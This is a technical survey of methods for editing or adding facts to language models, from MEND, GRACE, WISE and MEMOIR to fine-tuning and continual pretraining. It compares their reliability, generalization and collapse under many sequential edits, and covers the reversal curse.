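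MEND handles several edits at once by adding up the separate weight changes, without correcting for how they interact. In a 139-million-parameter model, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.67 for 125 simultaneous ones. Sequential editing is even harder. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied MEND edits one after another to Llama 2 7B and measured a reliability of 0.95 after one edit, 0.26 after ten and zero after 100. Reliability probably falls because the editor network learned from the original model's gradients, and each edit moves the model further from the original.

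*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) also scores the model after the edit, but does so to improve locate-then-edit methods. It has no editor network. For each fact, it adjusts the target value v* that MEMIT or AlphaEdit then writes into the weights.

The problem it addresses is that those methods choose v* first and compute the weight change afterwards. Under a simplified analysis of a single MEMIT edit, the weight change closes only a fraction β of the gap between the current output and v*:

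β = ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = kᵀ(C₀ + K_pK_pᵀ)⁻¹k

As before, k is the new key, C₀ summarises the old keys and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. In the two-dimensional example, C₀ = diag(4, 1) and k = (1, 1) give ρ = 1.25 and β = 0.56, so MEMIT raised the output from 1 to only 2.11 when the target was 3. Across 500 zsRE edits, the 95th percentile of ρ was 49 times the 5th, yet the search for v* applied the same penalty to every fact.

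MetaKE simulates the weight update at the last edited layer and measures the simulated model's loss on the new fact and an unrelated prompt. It then passes the gradient back through the update formula to refine the target v*. After 15 rounds, it applies AlphaEdit's ordinary update with the refined target. With 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, MetaKE scored 96.8 on the edited questions and 92.5 on paraphrases, compared with 94.3 and 88.4 for AlphaEdit. MEND scored about 1 on both. When Liu and colleagues kept the simulation but blocked the gradient through it, MetaKE's advantage over AlphaEdit disappeared.

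### Edits stored as text

An added module can't damage the original weights, but it needs a trigger, a rule for deciding which questions the new facts concern. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which uses a trained scope classifier as its trigger. SERAC stores each edit as plain text, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married? Horacio Coppola". For every stored edit, the classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within that edit's scope. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second language model (the counterfactual model) reads that edit together with the question and answers. Otherwise the original model answers.

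This separation makes it possible to see which part causes the errors. One test included questions that follow from an edit without repeating it, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" after an edit about who leads the UK. The classifier recognised 98.5 percent of the easy questions within an edit's scope but only 85.5 percent of these harder ones. Given the right edit, the counterfactual model answered 98.7 percent of the hard questions correctly, so most failures came from the classifier. False alarms also cause errors, because the counterfactual model correctly answered only 12 percent of easy questions outside the scope and 4 percent of hard ones.

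SERAC's edits don't overwrite each other, and their order makes no difference. Each edit takes up about three kilobytes, but the store can grow without limit. A less obvious weakness is that SERAC doesn't use the original model when a question matches a stored edit. To answer "Where was Grete Stern's husband born?", the counterfactual model would have to produce the birthplace of her husband, Coppola, from its own weights, even if the much larger original model already stores it.

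*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces LightEdit, which also stores edits as text and uses a classifier to select relevant ones. It puts them in the original model's prompt instead of using a second model. To stop the model from giving the old answer, it lowers the scores of first tokens that were already likely without the edit. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, reliability and generalization were both 0.95 and locality was nearly 1.00. Without the classifier, locality fell to 0.46. LightEdit is close to retrieval augmentation, but it stores single facts instead of documents.

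### GRACE and the choice of radius

GRACE stores vectors instead of text. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the hidden state that reaches the layer when the model reads the edited question
- a value, which is a vector that gradient descent finds by searching for a layer output that leads to the new answer
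- a radius ε, which sets how close another hidden state must be to trigger the entry

GRACE measures the distance from a new question's hidden state to the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Otherwise, the layer runs with its original weights, and the model behaves exactly as it did before editing.

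The result therefore depends on the radius. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and the key for "To whom was Grete Stern married?" were (0, 0). The positions in this table are invented for illustration.

| Question | Hidden state | Distance from key | With ε = 1 | With ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To whom was Grete Stern married? | (0, 0) | 0 | New answer | New answer |
| When was Grete Stern married? | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | Original model | Triggers the edit by mistake |
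| Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | Original model, so the edit is missed | New answer |
| When was the clock tower built in London? | (6, 8) | 10 | Original model | Original model |

With a radius of 1, the model gives the new answer only to the original wording. With a radius of 2.5, it also answers the paraphrase correctly, but it is likely to answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked for the wedding date. No radius works for all four questions, because the date question is closer to the key than the paraphrase is. This can happen whenever hidden states reflect wording as well as meaning.

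GRACE also adjusts radii as edits arrive. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old entry's radius. If the answer is different, it adds a second entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In this example, adding the wedding date would reduce both radii to 0.75. The date question would then get its own answer, but the paraphrase about Stern's spouse would again fall outside the first entry's radius.

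With real hidden states, GRACE has tended to miss paraphrases. When Wang and colleagues applied 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, GRACE scored 0.93 on reliability and 1.00 on locality but only 0.08 on generalization.

### WISE and MEMOIR: added weights

WISE stores its edits in a copy of one feed-forward layer's second matrix. The original matrix W stays fixed, and gradient descent trains the copy W′ on the new answers. Unlike a GRACE value, the copy computes its output from the current question's activations, so it can handle wordings it was not trained on.

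The copy also supplies the trigger. For a question x with activations a(x), WISE calculates how far the two matrices' outputs differ:

Δ(x) = ‖(W′ − W)a(x)‖

If Δ(x) exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy. If it doesn't, the model uses the original matrix. The threshold is the lowest score of any edited question so far, so a single edit with a low score makes the trigger more sensitive for everything else. To keep edited and unrelated questions apart, WISE adds a second loss during editing. With x_e as the edited question, x_u as an unrelated one and the settings for Llama 2 7B, it is

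max(0, Δ(x_u) − 5) + max(0, 20 − Δ(x_e)) + max(0, 10 − (Δ(x_e) − Δ(x_u)))

This is zero once unrelated questions score at most 5 and edited ones at least 20.

Edits can still interfere with each other inside the copy. WISE divides the edits into groups and trains a separate copy for each group, changing only a random fifth of the entries. It then merges the copies. The changes for any two groups overlap in about 4 percent of all entries (0.2²), which limits the conflicts. In the same test of 1,000 edits to Llama 2, WISE scored 0.77 on reliability, 0.72 on generalization and 1.00 on locality. It answered fewer of the original questions correctly than GRACE but far more of the paraphrases.

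Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, divide the storage more finely. They add a second matrix W_m beside the original W₀. It starts at zero, and each edit changes only some of its columns. A mask, a list of zeros and ones, marks which columns an edit may use:

1. MEMOIR averages the question's activations over its tokens and subtracts the average for unrelated prompts.
2. It marks the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries (for Llama 3 8B).
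3. It shuffles the marked positions with a fixed permutation, the same for every question, so that edits don't all use the columns for the most active features.

Similar questions tend to have similar activations and therefore similar masks. MEMOIR saves the mask of every edit. For a new question, it finds the saved mask m that overlaps most with the question's own, and calculates

output = W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a) if the overlap is at least 0.4

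output = W₀a otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets to zero every column that the matched edit didn't use. Two random masks of this size would overlap by about 0.29 on average, so the threshold is not far above chance. When the trigger doesn't activate, the added matrix contributes nothing and the model gives its original answer.

In the paper's experiments with 1,000 edits, when the researchers chose each mask by hashing the exact input, reliability stayed at 0.95 but generalization dropped from 0.85 to 0.31, because a paraphrase no longer led to the same columns. When they instead used each question's own mask without looking for a match, locality fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

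### MEMOIR's test with 15,000 edits

Wang and colleagues then applied up to 15,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time. The table gives the scores after 1,000 and 15,000 edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.78 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| WISE | 0.66 → 0.43 | 0.64 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.37 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

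MEMOIR kept most of its edits, while WISE lost about a third of its reliability as more facts went into the same matrix. GRACE answered almost every edited question correctly but still missed paraphrases, even at the best of the three radii tested (1, 3 and 10). AlphaEdit's reliability had already fallen to 0.02 by 7,000 edits.

The scores measure performance on edited, rephrased and unrelated questions, following the evaluation used for WISE. The paper doesn't specify whether the model wrote its answers unaided or under teacher forcing, which makes a test easier because an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing methods within this test than for predicting what a user would see.

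Even the comparison with GRACE is uncertain. When Jung and colleagues applied 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE's reliability was 0.285, about the same as the unedited model's and far below the 1.00 in MEMOIR's test. Both groups used the same editing toolkit, EasyEdit, so the gap presumably comes from the model version, settings or scoring. In Jung and colleagues' test, the unedited model scored 0.27 on paraphrases. If it would score about the same under MEMOIR's scoring, then GRACE's edits had almost no effect on paraphrases in MEMOIR's test, where its generalization was 0.28 after 15,000 edits.

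A smaller experiment tested whether the edited models could use the new facts, with edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that depend on an edited one. One edit changed the country associated with the Academy Award for Best Picture to the Wassoulou Empire, a former state in West Africa, and the follow-up question asked for the continent. After 100 such edits to Llama 3, MEMOIR scored 0.98 on the edited facts but 0.20 on the questions that depended on them. On those dependent questions, WISE scored 0.10 and GRACE scored 0.01.

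## What happens when thousands of edits accumulate

Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit the side effects of each update but don't remove them. In sequential editing, every update acts on weights that earlier updates have changed, so the side effects build up. After enough edits, a model can undergo what researchers call model collapse, losing the facts added earlier and even its ability to answer ordinary questions or write coherent text.

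### From gradual forgetting to collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one CounterFact statement at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits in, a single update wiped out almost all the earlier edits, and the models could no longer do the tasks or take new edits. MEMIT, which they also applied one fact at a time, lasted about 1,400 edits in GPT-J.

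The edited layer's weights moved steadily away from their original values and jumped when the model collapsed. Gupta and colleagues argue that the rest of the network, which the edits left unchanged, could no longer process that layer's output correctly.

With ROME, a single edit could make a model collapse. An edit that had triggered a collapse also disabled a fresh model, moving its weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* reproduces such a case with an edit that places China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. The edit's subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, and the denominator in ROME's formula for Λ was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range. Dividing by a number close to zero makes the change to the weights enormous. MEMIT was more robust. The final edits in its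 sequences did no such damage to a fresh model, so the accumulated edits caused its collapse.

Collapse still happens with newer methods, and the usual editing scores can miss it. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of a model and an editing method, using their published settings. After 1,000 edits, three of the five scored at about chance on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam. AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 27.5 percent, MEMIT on Mistral 24.3 percent and a LoRA setup on Mistral 21.3 percent. Edit success stayed at 100 percent, and answers about neighbouring subjects looked normal. The MEMIT result should be read with some caution because the researchers estimated its summary of old keys from fewer samples than the published setting specifies.

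### Distortion in weakly used directions

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. They run n texts through a layer, subtract the average hidden state, and find the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which the hidden states vary. Each direction has a singular value σ_k. The typical size of a hidden state's component along u_k is σ_k / √n. If an edit shifts the hidden state by Δh, the shift along u_k is c_k = u_kᵀΔh. Dividing it by the typical size gives the relative distortion:

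R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Suppose n is 10,000 and an edit causes a shift of 0.001 in each of two directions. Then √n |c_k| is 0.1 for both, and

σ = 500 gives R = 0.1 / 500 = 0.0002

σ = 0.01 gives R = 0.1 / 0.01 = 10

The same shift is 0.02 percent of the normal signal in the first direction and ten times the normal signal in the second. Real layers have a wider range. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the singular values ran from 505 to 0.00012. Any part of an edit that happens to fall in a weak direction will be large compared with what the model normally produces there. Ren and colleagues don't assume that edits are aimed at these directions.

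The analysis makes three assumptions:

- Hidden states vary very unevenly, with almost no signal in some directions. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The directions u_k stay roughly the same from one edit to the next.

In the worst case, all T edits push the same way along a weak direction, and the total distortion is T times the distortion from one edit. Pushes with random signs would partly cancel, and the total would typically grow with √T, or about 32-fold over 1,000 edits instead of 1,000-fold. The third assumption also fails in long sequences of edits. Ren and colleagues measured the weak directions and found that they drift rapidly as edits accumulate, which they expect to make the damage worse than the formula predicts.

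It is less clear that this kind of distortion ruins a model. Later layers may hardly use a direction that carries almost no signal, in which case even a distortion of 10 would change little. Ren and colleagues treat a large R_k as a sign of risk, and they compared its median with the models' scores during editing. Its rank correlation with reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is not significantly different from zero. Distortion and damage both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they could correlate without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

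### Tests on ordinary and reasoning models

The same paper's experiments are stronger evidence against repeatedly editing weights. Models wrote their answers unaided, and a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the target. On zsRE, ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on all four measures as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit kept a reliability of 69.5 and a generalization of 55.5 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but its portability was 8.6.

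Ren and colleagues compared these methods with SCR, a simple form of retrieval augmentation that stores new facts as text. SCR outperformed every method that changed the model's parameters. The table shows results on zsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
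| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.47 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 24.75 |
| ROME, sequential | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 | 22.35 |
| AlphaEdit, sequential | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.16 |
| SCR, sequential | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.19 |

The locality column appears to count correct answers instead of unchanged ones, since an unedited model would otherwise score 100. SCR did not lower this score, while sequential AlphaEdit halved it.

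Accumulation destroyed ROME's edits. AlphaEdit's average was low, but it was about the same after single edits, so accumulation can't explain it. Case studies by Ren and colleagues suggest a problem specific to reasoning models. An edited model may give the new answer as its next token, then return to the old one as it reasons, or produce a made-up explanation that makes its reasoning look coherent.

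They also tested the edited models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. ROME lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points after 10 edits and brought it close to zero after 100. MEND reduced it to zero after 10. AlphaEdit stayed close to the original model after 100 edits and sometimes scored slightly higher. AlphaEdit's result is an important exception to the paper's conclusion that editing parameters consistently damages core abilities, although 100 edits is a short sequence.

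SCR's main drawback is slower answers, because every question requires a search and a longer prompt. An edit to the weights takes longer to make but does not slow down the answers. The comparison also omits two kinds of weight editing that other researchers have developed much further.

### Training on all the edits together

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame much of fine-tuning's poor record as an editing method on the order of training. Editing researchers usually train a model on one fact until the model learns it, then move on to the next and never return. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set several times in shuffled order, so every fact keeps contributing to the loss.

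One experiment compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 zsRE facts with Llama 3 8B Instruct, using one fact per update in both cases. For FT-M, a method that fine-tunes a few chosen weights, switching from depth-first to breadth-first training raised reliability from 75.3 to 99.7 percent. When the facts were divided into five groups, from oldest to newest, reliability after depth-first training was 51, 71, 76, 86 and 96 percent, so the model had forgotten the oldest facts most. After breadth-first training, every group scored between 97 and 99 percent.

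AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, improved from 3.8 to 90.5 percent. Its score of zero in Ren and colleagues' sequential test on the reasoning model may therefore reflect the order of training more than any limit on what the weights can hold. The change in order didn't help FT-L, which stayed at zero because it trains only on the last token of each answer.

Breadth-first training did less for FT-M's general abilities. Its average on five general benchmarks rose from 28.3 to 39.3, still below the unedited model's 57.3. Averaging gradients over mini-batches of several facts recovered much of the loss. The researchers then fine-tuned each of 160 parts of Llama 3 8B separately. Almost any part could learn the edits, but training a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer did the least harm to other abilities.

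The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a well-chosen location. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, the method scored 99.0 on reliability and 75.8 on generalization, and the model averaged 57.0 on the general benchmarks. With 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, the method scored 99.8 on reliability and 57.6 on generalization, while the model's average on the general benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

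It is debatable whether breadth-first training still counts as sequential editing, because it returns to each fact after the model has learned others. The results show that a small part of a model can hold 100,000 facts, but not that a fact would survive thousands of later edits without further training on it.

Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive one at a time. A developer can add an urgent edit to the accumulated set and fine-tune on everything again, or collect less urgent edits into small batches first. They consider both options practical because fine-tuning takes so little compute.

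Total training time depends heavily on how often the developer retrains. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per edit for zsRE on Llama 3 8B. If the time grows in proportion to the number of facts, one round of training on 100,000 facts would take 7.5 hours. Building up a set of 1,000 facts would take about 37 hours if the developer retrained after every edit, but 25 minutes if they retrained after every hundred. The reply is therefore convincing for daily or weekly updates and less so for a large set that needs immediate corrections. The developer must also keep past edits and delete any that newer ones replace.

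### Rescaling updates with running statistics

Other methods keep the edits in sequence and change how the editor computes each update. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two vectors as MEND: the hidden state h that enters the edited matrix, and the gradient v of the loss with respect to that matrix's output. It needs no trained editor network. It joins them into one vector, z = [h; v], and tracks the mean m and standard deviation s of every entry across all edits so far.

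Suppose there have been N edits and a new batch of n arrives, with mean z̄ and variance Var(z). Let Q be the running sum of squared deviations. UltraEdit updates its statistics and rescales each new vector as follows, where the first line uses the old value of m:

Q ← Q + n Var(z) + (Nn / (N + n)) (z̄ − m)²

m ← m + (n / (N + n)) (z̄ − m)

s = √(Q / (N + n − 1))

z̃ = (z − m) / s

It then splits z̃ back into a rescaled hidden state h̃ and a rescaled gradient ṽ. The desired change in the matrix's output for each fact is −η‖h̃‖²ṽ, where η is a step size. With the original hidden states as the columns of H and the desired changes as the columns of V, the update to the weights is

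D = V Hᵀ (HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This formula has the same form as MEMIT's update, but with λI in place of C₀, the summary of old keys. It therefore contains no explicit record of old knowledge. Gu and colleagues argue that the normalization preserves that knowledge instead.

The rescaling divides each entry of the gradient by how much that entry usually varies, so a few large entries can't dominate the update. A deviation of 0.02 becomes 2 in an entry that usually varies by 0.01, but stays 0.02 in one that usually varies by 1. The rescaling also subtracts the mean, which removes whatever all the edits have in common. That shared part would otherwise push the weights in the same direction repeatedly, as in the worst case of Ren and colleagues' theory.

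*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLEdit, which combines this normalization with a trained editor network. Unlike MEND, RLEdit trains the editor on whole sequences of edits, with the language model changing after each one. At each step, the loss covers the new fact, an unrelated question, several recent edits and the size of the update. Training updates the editor's weights only at the end of the sequence, to reduce the total loss. Li and colleagues report satisfactory results after 20,000 edits.

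In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods with 20,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B. The model's retention of earlier edits and general knowledge began to decline significantly after 5,000 edits. Their method, also called HiEdit, learns which layers to change for each edit. It outperformed RLEdit by 8.5 percent on average while changing half as many layers.

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why normalization helps. They applied the second half of a long sequence of edits both to a model that had received the first half and to one that had not. The later edits worked better on the model that had received the earlier ones. This is surprising, because one would expect each edit to make the next one harder.

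The proposed explanation is that early edits provide data for estimating m and s. Better estimates keep updates moderately sized and make updates for unrelated facts nearly perpendicular, so those updates interfere less with each other. The model then changes slowly, and the statistics from earlier edits remain useful for later ones.

Ma and colleagues prove a version of this, but only for edits drawn independently from one distribution and for gradients whose distribution drifts less and less over time. A stream of real news may not meet these conditions. In one experiment, they made the first edits with medical facts and the rest with general ones, and scores changed by only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that some mismatch does little harm.

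The editing method StableEdit makes a set of warm-up edits before the real ones. It also replaces entry-by-entry rescaling of gradients with full whitening, which removes correlations between entries. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 72.4 on the edited questions with StableEdit and 69.0 with UltraEdit, compared with 24.9 for the unedited model. Gu and colleagues used UltraEdit to make two million edits from their own dataset.

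The evidence that normalization prevents collapse is mixed. When Ma and colleagues removed it from StableEdit, the score on edited questions in Mistral 7B fell from 78.9 to 39.1, the same as the unedited model's score. The other four scores also matched the unedited model's almost exactly. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as a dramatic collapse, but the updates had evidently become too small to affect the model. This test therefore shows that normalization makes the edits effective, but doesn't show that it protects the model.

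In one comparison on general language tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed fairly stable through 30,000 edits with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit, but deteriorated quickly with methods that lack normalization. However, Yang and colleagues found that general abilities declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits with both UltraEdit and RLEdit.

Their results for the edited facts differ even more. UltraEdit scored 90.1 in Ma and colleagues' test after 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, but 34.9 in Yang and colleagues' test after only 3,000 edits to the same model. Ma and colleagues scored matching tokens, while Yang and colleagues made the model write its answers unaided. The results for 500,000 edits also come from token matching, so they probably overstate how many of the facts a user could get from the model.

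### Keeping a fact and using it

A model can keep an edited answer through thousands of later edits but gain little ability to combine it with other facts. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, StableEdit raised the score on edited questions from 39.1 to 78.9, but the score on questions that combine two facts rose only from 29.9 to 37.2.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, separate the two problems more clearly. Their method, GLIME, fine-tunes a model on each new fact with three additions:

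- It trains again on three earlier edits at the same time (replay).
- It removes from the gradient the directions that earlier updates used.
- It trains the model to prefer the better of two responses to prompts unrelated to the edits.

The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one fact at a time using MQuAKE-Remastered, a benchmark that includes multi-step questions, and tested the model after the last edit. When the model wrote its answers unaided, GLIME scored 83.0 percent on the edited questions and 18.4 percent on the multi-step ones, compared with 60.4 and 7.9 percent for AlphaEdit.

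Replay mainly helped the model keep its edits. Without it, the score on edited questions fell to 65.7 percent. Without the preference training, that score was almost unchanged at 82.6 percent, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts dropped from 63.3 to 1.4 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so the model probably failed to choose a valid option in most cases. It could still state the facts but had lost some of the general ability needed to answer in another format.

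Even a single edit may not carry over to other forms of prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that after a successful edit in question form, models failed to give the same fact about 70 percent of the time when completing a sentence. One edit set 1904 as the answer to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth, but GPT-2 XL completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with April 15, 1869.

Richer training material may help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts in stories instead of isolated statements and trains the model to reason with them in several steps. The paper divides the edits into five batches and, after each one, tests the model on all earlier batches. Scores on the earlier batches declined only modestly, portability stayed higher than with the comparison methods, and the model's MMLU score didn't fall. But the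 test had only five rounds of training, while the other experiments made thousands of separate updates, so it remains uncertain how well the method works over a long sequence.

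## Continual pretraining on documents as they stand

The simplest way to add a document to a model is to resume next-token training on it. With enough passes, the model learns to reproduce the text almost perfectly but may still fail most questions about it. Whether it can answer them depends largely on how often each fact appears in the training text, and in how many different wordings.

### Reciting a document and answering questions about it

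Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They tracked perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

After ten passes, the 7B model's perplexity on these articles had fallen to about 1, so it gave nearly every next token a probability close to 1. Its closed-book accuracy on questions about the films rose only from 9.5 to 27.6 percent, and supervised fine-tuning on questions about other films brought it to 30.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues call this low accuracy despite low perplexity the "perplexity curse". With the right article in the prompt, the original model answered 72.2 percent of the questions correctly. The 70B model reached 46.4 percent after both kinds of training, but 78.2 percent with the article in the prompt.

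One article in their dataset says in the middle of a paragraph, "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame". Training on it raises

p("Jennifer Lame" | the article so far, "Editing was handled by")

while a user needs a high value of

p("Jennifer Lame" | "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?")

Because the sentence about editing doesn't name the film, the model can learn to complete it from the surrounding words without linking the editor to the title.

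### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the problem with 100,000 invented people, whose details a model could learn only from the training text. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

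When each person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99 percent accuracy. But after fine-tuning, they answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Larger models and more than a thousand passes over the biographies didn't help. Neither did fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the model less, so forgetting during fine-tuning is not the main cause of the low score.

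With the same architecture and training settings, the models were much more accurate when the biographies varied. Five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, raised accuracy to 41 percent. The same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70 percent, and five biographies that varied in both wording and order raised it to 96.6 percent.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name. With five varied biographies, it was almost always right before any of the details had appeared. The first model had learned something like

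p(employer | name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject)

and the question supplies only the name. Varying the order breaks this dependence, because the employer sometimes comes straight after the name. In the fixed-order biographies only the birth date did, and it was the one detail that the model could often recall, for 33 percent of people.

Models pretrained on the web seem to start with an advantage. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy improved for the others too, so a model may learn a general way to attach facts to names. Jiang and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on biographies of this kind, and it answered 29.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 95.2 percent when the biography was in the prompt. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same dataset, also describes varied text as crucial for acquiring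 knowledge rather than memorizing sentences.

### How much variety helps with real news

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested varied wording on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, using 468 questions. They trained the 7B chat version of Llama 2, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, and had another language model judge its answers.

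Two training passes over the original articles improved accuracy only modestly. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of reworded versions of each article from 1 to 40. Versions from a single paraphrasing prompt brought the model's accuracy close to that of a retrieval system that searched for short passages. Versions from four prompts, three for different styles and one for question-answer pairs, brought it close to that of a system that retrieved whole articles. That accuracy was a few points below the score with the correct article in the prompt.

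The question-answer pairs may have made the test easier, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the training material. Without the pairs, the score fell to about the level of simple paraphrasing. Plain paraphrases written by Llama 2 worked as well as those written by GPT-4o, so the benefit of paraphrasing doesn't depend on using a stronger model that may already have been trained on the news.

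This experiment separates variety from repetition less cleanly than the biographies do, because the run on forty versions also involved far more training, and the run on the original articles had no extra passes to match. The practical result is still striking, and Abonizio and colleagues see it as a sign of inefficiency: "learning a small piece of information should not require 20 variations".

### The reversal curse

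Even many paraphrases of a fact don't help a model answer a question that reverses the order in which the fact was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

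When the training facts put the description first, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time if the question contained the description, but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time if the question contained the name. When the facts put the name first, it was right 50.0 percent of the time on questions in the same order and 0.0 percent on questions in the reverse order. On those reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store during training.

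Real facts show a similar asymmetry. In a test on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since Berglund and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data and the model may have been trained to withhold personal information. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

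The curse comes partly from left-to-right training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model with a different training objective, on one of these reversal tasks. GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored zero, but a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. A developer with only a few facts to add can instead state each one in both orders.

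### Gains and losses after each exposure

A fact also has to appear often enough in the training data for a model to learn it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its usual data. They added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between appearances.

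After every step, they measured the log probability ℓ of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one paraphrased, and one that combined information from several sentences. It jumped after each exposure and then declined. They express what remains t steps after the last peak as a share of the total gain:

R(t) = (ℓₜ − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

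Every doubling of the time since the peak therefore removes the same share of the gain. In the 7B model after training on 500 billion tokens, the decay constant a for paraphrased test sentences was 0.25 after identical passages and 0.23 after varied ones. Identical passages produced larger jumps, but these faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were similar.

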